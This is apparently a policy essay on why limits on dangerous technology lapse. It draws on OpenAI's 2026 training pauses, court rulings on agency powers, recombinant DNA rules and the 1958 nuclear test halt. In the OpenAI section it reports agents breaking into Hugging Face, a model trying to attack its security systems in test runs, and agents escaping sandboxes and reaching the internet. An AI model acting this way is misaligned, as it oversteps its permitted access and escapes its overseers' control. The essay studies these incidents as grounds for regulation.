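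Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) combines the two kinds of condition. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, says people should build systems beyond controllable tools only once they have the scientific understanding and the governance to do it safely. He wants humanity as a whole to make that decision. But his plan also lets the United States pause first and lift its pause if other countries do not comply.

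This condition gives foreign governments a reason to join, because they would otherwise face an American AI industry free of limits. It also makes the pause easier to defend at home against the charge that the United States would be restricting only itself. But the American government would presumably decide whether others were complying, and companies that stood to gain from a finding of noncompliance would pressure it. Intelligence about secret training runs is likely to be uncertain. Officials who wanted to end the pause could point to one suspicious data center, much as the naval powers relied on reports and a refusal to answer, and outsiders might have no way to check the claim.

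How long a limit lasts also depends on whether all of its conditions must be met or only one. The Statement on Superintelligence requires both of its conditions to be met, while either of Aguirre's could end an American pause. If each condition had a 20% chance of being met within five years, independently of the other, there would be a 4% chance that both were met and a 36% chance that at least one was. A cap that either condition can end may last only until the easier one is met.

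### OpenAI's hold on its largest run

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training after pretraining in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. No law or government order was involved. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had critical cyber capabilities. Its own safety framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

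OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The company would delay its largest run for longer. Before going ahead with that run, it wanted to do smaller training runs, check that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence that the models behaved as intended. It did not publish a test score or any other threshold for going ahead, and it did not name anyone outside the company to judge whether it was ready.

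OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it did so after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The stated reason had shifted slightly in ten days, from evidence about how models behave to the adoption of requirements. The new reason resembles the condition for ending the gain-of-function pause.

OpenAI published some evidence about behaviour from simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging for Astra, but the paused run was meant for future versions of it, and results from one model are only partial evidence about a more capable successor. OpenAI also designed, conducted and interpreted the tests itself.

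OpenAI also had a strong interest in the answer. It said the stricter security had caused great cost and delay, and it estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. Still, OpenAI knew more about its models than anyone else, and it examined each type of work separately instead of releasing everything together. It moved safety research to the secure systems first and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold after the largest one had restarted. A regulator could release work in the same order.

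In September, about three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. To test its defences, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. So the requirements that had justified the August restart left serious gaps. It isn't known whether the restarted run was involved in the September incident.

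OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems during a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

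## A court ruling that ended the US eviction moratorium

The limits described so far ended because legislators, officials or companies wanted them to end, or did not act to keep them. In August 2021 the Supreme Court ended a federal eviction ban that the government was still trying to keep. The Court relied on a principle that would also threaten a compute cap imposed without a new act of Congress.

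### An expired law and an agency order

Congress passed the first version of the eviction moratorium in March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It protected tenants for 120 days if their homes were in properties that took part in federal assistance programmes or had federally backed loans. The protection expired in July and Congress did not renew it, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021). In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, issued its own order. It protected tenants nationwide who declared financial need, and it made violations a crime. It was due to end on 31 December, but Congress extended it by a month, and the CDC then extended it three more times, finally to the end of July 2021.

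The CDC based the moratorium on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. The section's first sentence lets officials make the regulations they judge necessary to stop disease from spreading between states. The second gives examples, including inspection, fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals. Officials had mostly used the power to quarantine people and to ban the sale of animals that carried disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

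Estate agents and landlords in Alabama and Georgia sued to end the eviction ban, and on 5 May 2021 a federal judge ruled that the CDC had no power to impose it. She suspended her judgment while the government appealed. The landlords asked the Supreme Court to lift the suspension, and on 29 June it refused by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, agreed that the CDC lacked the power, but he voted to leave the ban in place because it had only weeks to run and the time would help officials distribute rental assistance. He wrote that any extension past 31 July would need "clear and specific congressional authorization".

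Congress did not extend the ban, and it lapsed. Three days later the CDC issued a new one, to run until 3 October in counties with substantial or high transmission of the virus. It soon covered over 90% of counties. President Biden acknowledged that most legal scholars expected the new ban to fail, but said the litigation would give officials more time to hand out aid. The landlords returned to the Supreme Court on 20 August, according to SCOTUSblog. Six days later the justices voted six to three to lift the stay, which ended the new ban after 23 days.

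### The reasons and the dissent

The majority read the two sentences of section 361(a) together. Fumigating a building or destroying infected goods attacks a disease directly. An eviction ban works much less directly, since only some evicted tenants would move to another state and only some of those would be infected.

The majority added that even if the wording were ambiguous, the scale of the claimed power would count against the government. The order covered at least 80% of the country, including between 6 million and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The justices took the nearly $50 billion Congress had provided in rental assistance as a rough measure of the economic stakes. Relations between landlords and tenants are also mainly a matter for the states, and no earlier regulation under the section had come close to the moratorium in size.

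Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, thought the statute's first sentence gave the CDC broad authority and the second added to it. He noted that the statute undoubtedly allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than an eviction ban does. He also objected that the Court had acted without full briefing or argument.

Breyer also argued that Congress had accepted the CDC's reading of the law when it extended the moratorium for one month. The majority stressed instead that Congress had let its own ban expire, and had then failed to act despite several weeks' notice that a further extension would almost surely need new legislation. An agency that capped training compute could not count on a short extension in a spending bill to protect the cap in court.

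Because the courts kept the stay in place, the CDC could continue its ban for almost four months after the first ruling against it. A government could similarly gain time with a legally weak cap. But a short gap matters much more for training than for evictions. Landlords could do little in the three days between the old ban and the new one, but the million-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform 10^26 FLOP in that time. A developer with a run ready to start could train during any gap between a ruling against a cap and a stay from a higher court.

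Evictions rose in the months after the ruling, but there was no immediate surge. They stayed below pre-pandemic levels for the rest of 2021, according to the Eviction Lab at Princeton University, which tracks court filings. Rental assistance and state eviction bans are probably much of the reason. If a federal compute cap ended, nothing like rental assistance would soften the effect, though state caps might remain.

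### Major questions and the end of deference

The principle behind the eviction ruling is now called the major questions doctrine. Under it, executive agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for actions of extraordinary breadth or economic and political significance (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The justices are most sceptical when an agency claims to find a sweeping new power in an old statute.

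A majority of the Court first used that name in West Virginia v. EPA in June 2022. The Obama administration had used a little-known section of the Clean Air Act to set emission limits that power companies would have met largely by moving from coal to gas, wind and solar. The act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base limits on the "best system of emission reduction". Six justices held that this phrase did not clearly allow the agency to reorganise electricity generation. The limits had never taken effect, because the Court suspended them in 2016.

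In Loper Bright v. Raimondo, two years later, the Court abandoned Chevron deference, a 1984 rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they still respect a choice that Congress has openly left to an agency. How a court reviewed a compute cap would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the statute behind it. If Congress told a secretary to set a FLOP ceiling within stated bounds, a court would check that the ceiling fell within them and review the secretary's reasons. Under a statute that told her only to keep AI safe, the court would decide independently whether she had the power to forbid training.

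President Donald Trump imposed tariffs on most imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president respond to foreign threats after declaring a national emergency. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, and they refused to make an exception to it for emergency statutes or foreign affairs. Kagan, Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough to decide the case.

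The part about the major questions doctrine therefore had only three votes and is not binding. Kavanaugh, who dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, had written in 2025 that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security. A president who presented a compute cap as a security measure might avoid the doctrine but could still lose, as Trump did, if enough justices read the statute more narrowly.

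A court challenge can also take a long time. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but stayed their decisions, so the first tariffs remained in force for about a year.

### Existing powers that could support a cap

No president has claimed the power to cap AI training, so no court has ruled on it. The published legal analysis is mostly about related uses of the same statutes.

The Defense Production Act, the basis for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, is an obvious candidate for justifying a cap on training compute. It also lets a president put defence contracts ahead of other orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Government lawyers could argue that chips are such materials, and that a president may direct them away from large training runs. That would be difficult to argue, because the act is meant to get goods produced for defence,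 while a cap would leave the chips with their owners and stop one use of them. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, a president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption.

Presidents have used the act widely. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the act has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. But he is describing subsidies to favoured industries, and the companies that receive them have no reason to sue.

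An administration could also use the act as leverage. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using it to press Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, which the Pentagon denied, according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law*. The Post's source said the law could force Nvidia to move production to military projects but gave the government no clear way to install a chief executive. Officials could threaten developers with defence orders until they agreed to limit training. Such an agreement would be hard to challenge in court, because the government would not have issued a ban, but a later administration could easily drop it.

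Export control law is much better suited to controlling what leaves the country than to controlling domestic training. A company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there exports nothing. The Commerce Department can treat sharing technology with a foreign employee as an export, so it could make a large training run much harder for a company with foreign researchers. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for the worldwide scope of the June 2026 restriction on Anthropic, and a ban on domestic training would stretch the law further. Still, Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 export control act from most ordinary judicial review, so a challenger would have to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

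The tariff ruling does not rule out a compute cap under IEEPA, because a cap is not a tax and the statute lets a president "prohibit" certain transactions as well as regulate them. But the president must declare an emergency over a threat that comes at least in large part from abroad, and the powers apply to property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. To cover an American company's chips in an American data center, the government would have to rely on something like foreign shareholders or customers. A ban on renting chips to foreign developers would fit the statute far better. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

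Bills now before Congress could weaken these claims. One from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. A judge might ask why legislators would propose such powers if the president already had them. Bills that never pass are weak evidence of what an older statute means, but the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA* mentioned that Congress had repeatedly rejected similar climate programmes.

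A state can also ask a court to impose a limit. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Such an order would bind only one company, and an appeals court could lift it within days.

A cap that Congress itself enacted, with a figure in FLOP, would avoid most of these problems. If the law let an official change the figure, opponents could argue that Congress had given that official too much legislative power. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on that ground since 1935, and it rejected such a challenge in 2025. Owners of idle chips might also demand compensation, arguing that the government had taken their property, but if they won, they would normally get money and the cap would stay in place.

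### The free-speech challenge

Even an act of Congress would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Developers who challenged a cap could cite two cases about encryption software. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export strong encryption and treated posting the code online as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 three judges of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one in his favour. They held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was a prior restraint because it required people to get official permission before they could speak. But the court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules. The opinion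 is therefore not binding precedent, although lawyers still cite it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a ruling from a different appeals court in 2000 that still stands. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges must also consider what the code does. The government may regulate the code's function if the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

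A developer could argue that training is how it creates an expressive work, and that limiting computation is like limiting paper. The Supreme Court has accepted arguments of this kind. In 1976 it struck down limits on campaign spending because effective political speech costs money, and in 1983 it struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper.

The government could reply that a cap regulates conduct and scale. Anyone could still write and publish code, and run it below the cap. The cap would be the same whether a model was trained on poetry or chemistry, so it would not depend on content. Model weights are also poor evidence of expression, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, the way Junger's readers could from his code. A ban on publishing weights or research papers would be harder to defend.

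The government's reply probably satisfies the test in Junger, as long as FLOP remain a reasonable guide to danger. If better algorithms later let developers build dangerous models below the cap, the cap would fit its purpose less well. A developer could then challenge it again with better evidence and might win, even if the cap had survived the first lawsuit.

Recent litigation has not settled the question. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota law against AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures, calling it a restriction on speech. The Justice Department supported xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The judge twice refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The company has appealed. A developer facing a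 compute cap would have strong reason to sue immediately, and could cite a specific training run it had cancelled as evidence of harm.

### Pre-emption of a state cap

A state cap would face the same free-speech challenge, and valid federal law could override it without the state's consent. A president cannot override state law alone, but he can pressure states to drop their rules. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to any state whose AI rules count as "onerous".

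In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission had no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By late November neither the task force nor the commission's theory appears to have led to a ruling that overrode a state law.

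During the federal campaign, states have also backed away from AI rules outside court. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices. In Utah, a Republican bill would have required developers training above 10^26 operations to report safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish safety plans. The White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast. Legislators might likewise repeal or weaken a state cap on training compute because of a lawsuit that no court had yet decided.

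If no federal statute overrides a state cap, the strongest argument against it may be that it interferes with trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even if farmers raised them in other states. A state could probably limit training within its borders, but a developer could avoid the limit by moving the run to a data center in another state.

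Whether a state cap on training could survive a federal law would depend largely on the law's wording. The freeze on state laws in the Great American AI Act would almost certainly have covered a cap. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding duties in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A cap falls outside these areas, so it might survive, though a developer could argue that it obstructed the federal scheme. Trahan's November outline spares stricter state laws. A cap would presumably qualify, but a court might have to decide.

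Industry wants one set of national AI rules, but 26 attorneys general from both parties asked congressional leaders in September not to let federal law override state AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). At a panel in Washington on 1 December, a Utah legislator and a privacy advocate both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

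## Changing views of risk, from recombinant DNA to AI

A limit may lapse or be reversed when the people who asked for it decide that the risk is smaller than they thought, or stop thinking about it. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA. By 1981, one of them, David Baltimore, was proposing to make the resulting federal rules voluntary.

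### From a moratorium to federal guidelines

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1973 researchers in California put such DNA into *E. coli*, a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and the bacteria copied it each time they divided. Some scientists worried that someone might accidentally create bacteria that carried cancer genes or resisted antibiotics, and that these might escape from a laboratory and spread, though nobody knew how likely this was.

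In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and other prominent researchers published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria types of antibiotic resistance that their species lacked, and the second as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria.

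About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium with a scale of precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military uses, so the participants dealt mainly with laboratory accidents.

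The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the scale into detailed guidelines, which its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued on 23 June 1976. The strictest of the four laboratory levels required airlocks and protective clothing. The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH funding, but Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, notes that other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress wanted to go further and introduced at least twelve bills, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. One proposal would have stopped all the research until the government had assessed the risk. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and none passed.

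### How NIH loosened the rules

Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, admitted that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who understood how unlikely K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was to start an epidemic. NIH had also not included a procedure for changing the guidelines, so they stayed almost the same for two and a half years while the science advanced.

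Two workshops provided much of the evidence for the first revision. In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what scientists knew about K-12 and other host bacteria. In January 1978 virologists at Ascot, England, concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in bacteria was no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and usually less. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium was less likely to produce a working animal protein by accident.

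Researchers also had practical reasons to want looser rules, and they particularly disliked waiting for NIH to approve every change to a project. Americans and Europeans could also each cite the other's rules as a reason to relax their own. At an NIH hearing in December 1977, one of the European scientists pressing for changes pointed out that European laboratories were already doing experiments that the American rules still prevented. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the same European committee later argued that stricter rules in Europe would put its own biologists at a disadvantage.

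NIH then loosened the guidelines in steps:

| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Exempted many experiments, lowered precautions for others and added a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Lowered precautions for some work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies, and let many researchers notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered precautions again and simplified notification |
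| July 1981 | Exempted work with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Kept the remaining rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, with advance review of certain experiments |

The 1979 revision also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. Until then, researchers had carried most of the burden of showing that an experiment was safe.

The European laboratories' main safety test came too late to influence that revision. Researchers had inserted DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, into plasmids and measured how well the products infected mouse cells. None was as infective as the virus's own DNA, and most were much less so. By February 1980, when the European committee called for a "radical simplification" of the rules, it could cite these results. The first large loosening seems to have depended more on expert judgement, and the later steps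 more on test results and a growing record of experiments without harm. The 1981 exemption began with a letter from the local safety committees, which had to handle the paperwork.

Baltimore and a colleague proposed the voluntary code in April 1981. NIH's advisory committee eventually rejected it, voting 17 to 3 instead for the version that took effect in 1982.

### What critics said of the process

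Most of the people who judged the danger wanted to do the experiments. Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in letting NIH regulate research that it also funded. Financial interests made the problem worse. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974. The two named inventors had signed Berg's letter four months earlier, and one of them co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* complained in 1977 that molecular biologists were giving briefings on Wall Street. The organisers of the Ascot workshop did not officially invite Britain's advisory group, which included members of the public.

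In *Molecular Politics*, Wright describes a contest among corporations, scientists and other groups for control of recombinant DNA technology. She rejects the simple explanation that the rules changed because scientists discovered the facts, and argues that much scientific uncertainty remained when governments dropped most of the controls.

The critics were right about the conflict of interest, but the scientists' judgement has held up well. The National Library of Medicine says that three decades of research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that caution delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thinks the lack of a clear way to revise the guidelines may have done more damage than their initial strictness.

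### New evidence and fading attention

People may worry less about a danger because they have learned that it is smaller than they feared, or because they lose interest when nothing goes wrong. Both happened with recombinant DNA. The workshops and the polyoma test gave people good reasons to relax. But Congress was already losing interest in 1977 and 1978, before the test results, and some researchers had never taken much notice of the rules. In early 1977 a scientist in San Francisco cloned rat insulin DNA using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. An observer in a nearby laboratory found that not knowing the rules was "almost chic" among the young scientists there.

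The American economist Anthony Downs described this loss of interest in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. In his issue-attention cycle, a problem exists for some time before most people notice it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are also confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Interest falls as people learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Another issue then replaces the problem, which receives little attention for a long time, apart from occasional revivals of interest.

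Downs expected this cycle when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and news about it stops being exciting. AI risk fits the first two conditions well. He also thought that agencies and policies created during the alarm usually outlast it, which is encouraging if a compute cap becomes law.

Ending a cap may be the right decision if new evidence has made people less afraid, but if they have only lost interest, the danger is the same and the cap has fewer defenders. An effective cap makes these two causes hard to tell apart because it prevents the visible harm that would justify it. Suppose people think training above the cap is equally likely to carry a 10% risk of a serious accident each year or no risk at all. Five years of such training without an accident would reduce the probability of the dangerous case from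 50% to about 37%. If everyone obeyed the cap, no such training would happen, so five years without an accident should leave the probability at 50%, though many voters and legislators would probably feel reassured.

A cap can also block research that would show it to be unnecessary. Fredrickson wrote that the Asilomar rules had made it harder to measure the actual risks, and in 1977 opponents of the research sued unsuccessfully to stop a planned safety test. Similarly, developers under a compute cap could not train a larger model to find out how it behaved. Regulators would need other evidence, such as results from tests on models below the cap or from a few closely supervised larger runs.

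### From the alarm of 2023 to the deregulation of 2025

Public concern about AI rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 that October, and European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December.

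The policy reversal in the United States began when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Companies also loosened their commitments, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. By then, models had become much more capable, the catastrophes some people had warned about had not happened, and the party in power in the United States had changed. But none of these reversals followed a discovery that AI was safer than people had feared.

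The European Union postponed part of its AI Act for more practical reasons. The act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late and it wanted to reduce the burden on business. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It did not postpone the separate duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

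The European delay dated from a calmer period, but it took effect just as people were becoming worried again because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. Similarly, a legislature could end a compute cap by completing a repeal it had started before a new incident.

### The return of alarm in 2026

In a September 2026 discussion on ChinaTalk, a technology newsletter and podcast, the writer Jasmine Sun argued that the Hugging Face attack had persuaded people who were unmoved by years of warnings about extinction. Journalists had dismissed earlier evidence as speculation or as the product of artificial tests, but this time a real company had lost control of its agents. Many people were also already angry about data centers. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, was less impressed because the model had been told to hack, and he doubted that the public cared much.

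Later that month, from 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast" in the United States, 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

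Older polls suggest that most of this concern was not new. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. A YouGov poll in July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up.

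Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He doesn't name the poll, but the figure matches a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, when the administration was removing such rules.

Public opinion seems to have shifted once, in 2023, and stayed wary while federal policy went in the opposite direction. People's attention to AI changed much more than their opinion of it. These polls used different questions, and the Pew series stops before the incidents of 2026, so the polls don't show whether the summer's events changed many minds or mainly made people who were already worried take their worries more seriously.

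### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* describes a swing from a brief era of deregulation towards more oversight. AI was only part of the reason Democrats won, as voters were also angry about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. Wiblin ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash.

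Data centers were the most visible AI issue. Voters approved bans or restrictions on them in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a pause on new data centers until the state adopts tougher rules. Such measures could shrink a compute overhang if they reduced the total number of chips, though developers may build elsewhere.

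From January, Democrats will chair the committees, decide which bills get a vote and be able to demand documents and testimony. They will also have more influence over spending bills, and their Senate majority can reject the president's nominees. The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic House committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. It predicts that a federal ban on state AI laws will become far less likely, which would help any state that wanted its own cap on training compute.

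A federal cap would still be difficult to pass. Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override a veto (Akin, *A Political Shakeup*, 2026). Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' count of 1 December, so they are at most 31 and 11 votes short. Wiblin thinks it would take another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack to change the president's mind or produce veto-proof majorities.

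Even that might not be enough. Newton points out that alarm about social media after the 2016 election never led Congress to pass meaningful regulation, and that judges and juries have done most of the regulating since.

### A cap adopted after a scare

If Congress acts after another incident, it will probably pass a cap when attention is at its highest, and the cap will have to survive after attention fades. Public opinion may remain favourable throughout, as it apparently did from 2023 to 2025, without protecting the cap. Voters who support a limit but rarely think about it put little pressure on officials, while a company with idle chips will keep lobbying against it.

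The timing of any renewal would then matter a great deal. If Congress had adopted a two-year cap in October 2023, the cap would have come up for renewal in October 2025, during the deregulation. A three-year cap would have come up in October 2026, when alarm was high again. Legislators can't predict these swings when they choose an expiry date. A permanent statute can stay in force through a period of low attention without a renewal vote.

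Anger about data centers may last longer than fear of a rogue model, since people see the buildings and pay the electricity bills. But a cap on single training runs would not stop construction, so voters who supported the cap because they opposed data centers could soon conclude that it had failed. Congressional hearings might do more to keep attention on the risks of AI, because they can publicize test results and near misses even if the cap has prevented serious accidents.

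A cap written in a hurry may also contain mistakes, as the 1976 guidelines did. Wiblin expects that after a severe incident many legislators will know little about AI and the public may want to punish the companies, so he recommends drafting good legislation beforehand. The drafters would have to decide how easily officials could change the cap later. A simple revision procedure would have let NIH correct its guidelines sooner, but a similar procedure for a compute cap would also let officials loosen it while few people were watching.

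## Rivalry, from the nuclear test moratorium to US–China competition in AI

A government can abandon a limit on a technology it still considers dangerous because it fears that a rival will abandon the limit first. Nuclear testing offers a close parallel. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in autumn 1958 without signing a treaty, and the halt lasted almost three years. The Soviet Union then resumed testing with less than two days' notice, and the United States followed two weeks later.

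### A halt without a treaty

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva and concluded that an inspection system could detect secret nuclear tests. On 22 August, President Dwight Eisenhower responded by offering to negotiate a permanent agreement (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The United States would stop testing for a year from the start of the talks unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He wanted the agreement to then extend the halt one year at a time, as long as inspections were working and other disarmament talks were making progress.

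Both countries hurried to test before the talks opened on 31 October. The United States carried out 29 tests in Nevada that month, four on the last day, and cancelled another because bad weather had delayed it past midnight. The Soviet Union tested intensively in the Arctic and then tested twice more, on 1 and 3 November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) said the November tests released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but he kept the suspension in place "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too. The suspension continued despite the Soviet violation because Eisenhower could choose how to respond and wanted the talks to succeed.

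In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to test again unless "the Western Powers" did, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *ATOM TESTS*. The American promise expired at the end of that year. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, said the United States was now free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance. He said it would also continue to design weapons and experiment in laboratories. The next day, Bankhardt (1959) was drafting a government reply to questions about how ready the country was to test again. The United States did not test for another 20 months, though its only promise during that time was to give notice before testing.

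France, which had never joined the halt, exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and carried out three more tests by April 1961. The Soviet Union had promised not to test unless Western powers did, without saying which powers counted, so it could argue that France, a NATO member, had broken the condition. Soviet diplomats complained about the French tests, but the tests were probably more of an excuse than a reason, since the Soviet Union waited a year and a half after the first one to resume its own. Still, they show how a country outside an agreement can give its members grounds to leave.

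### The Soviet Union resumes

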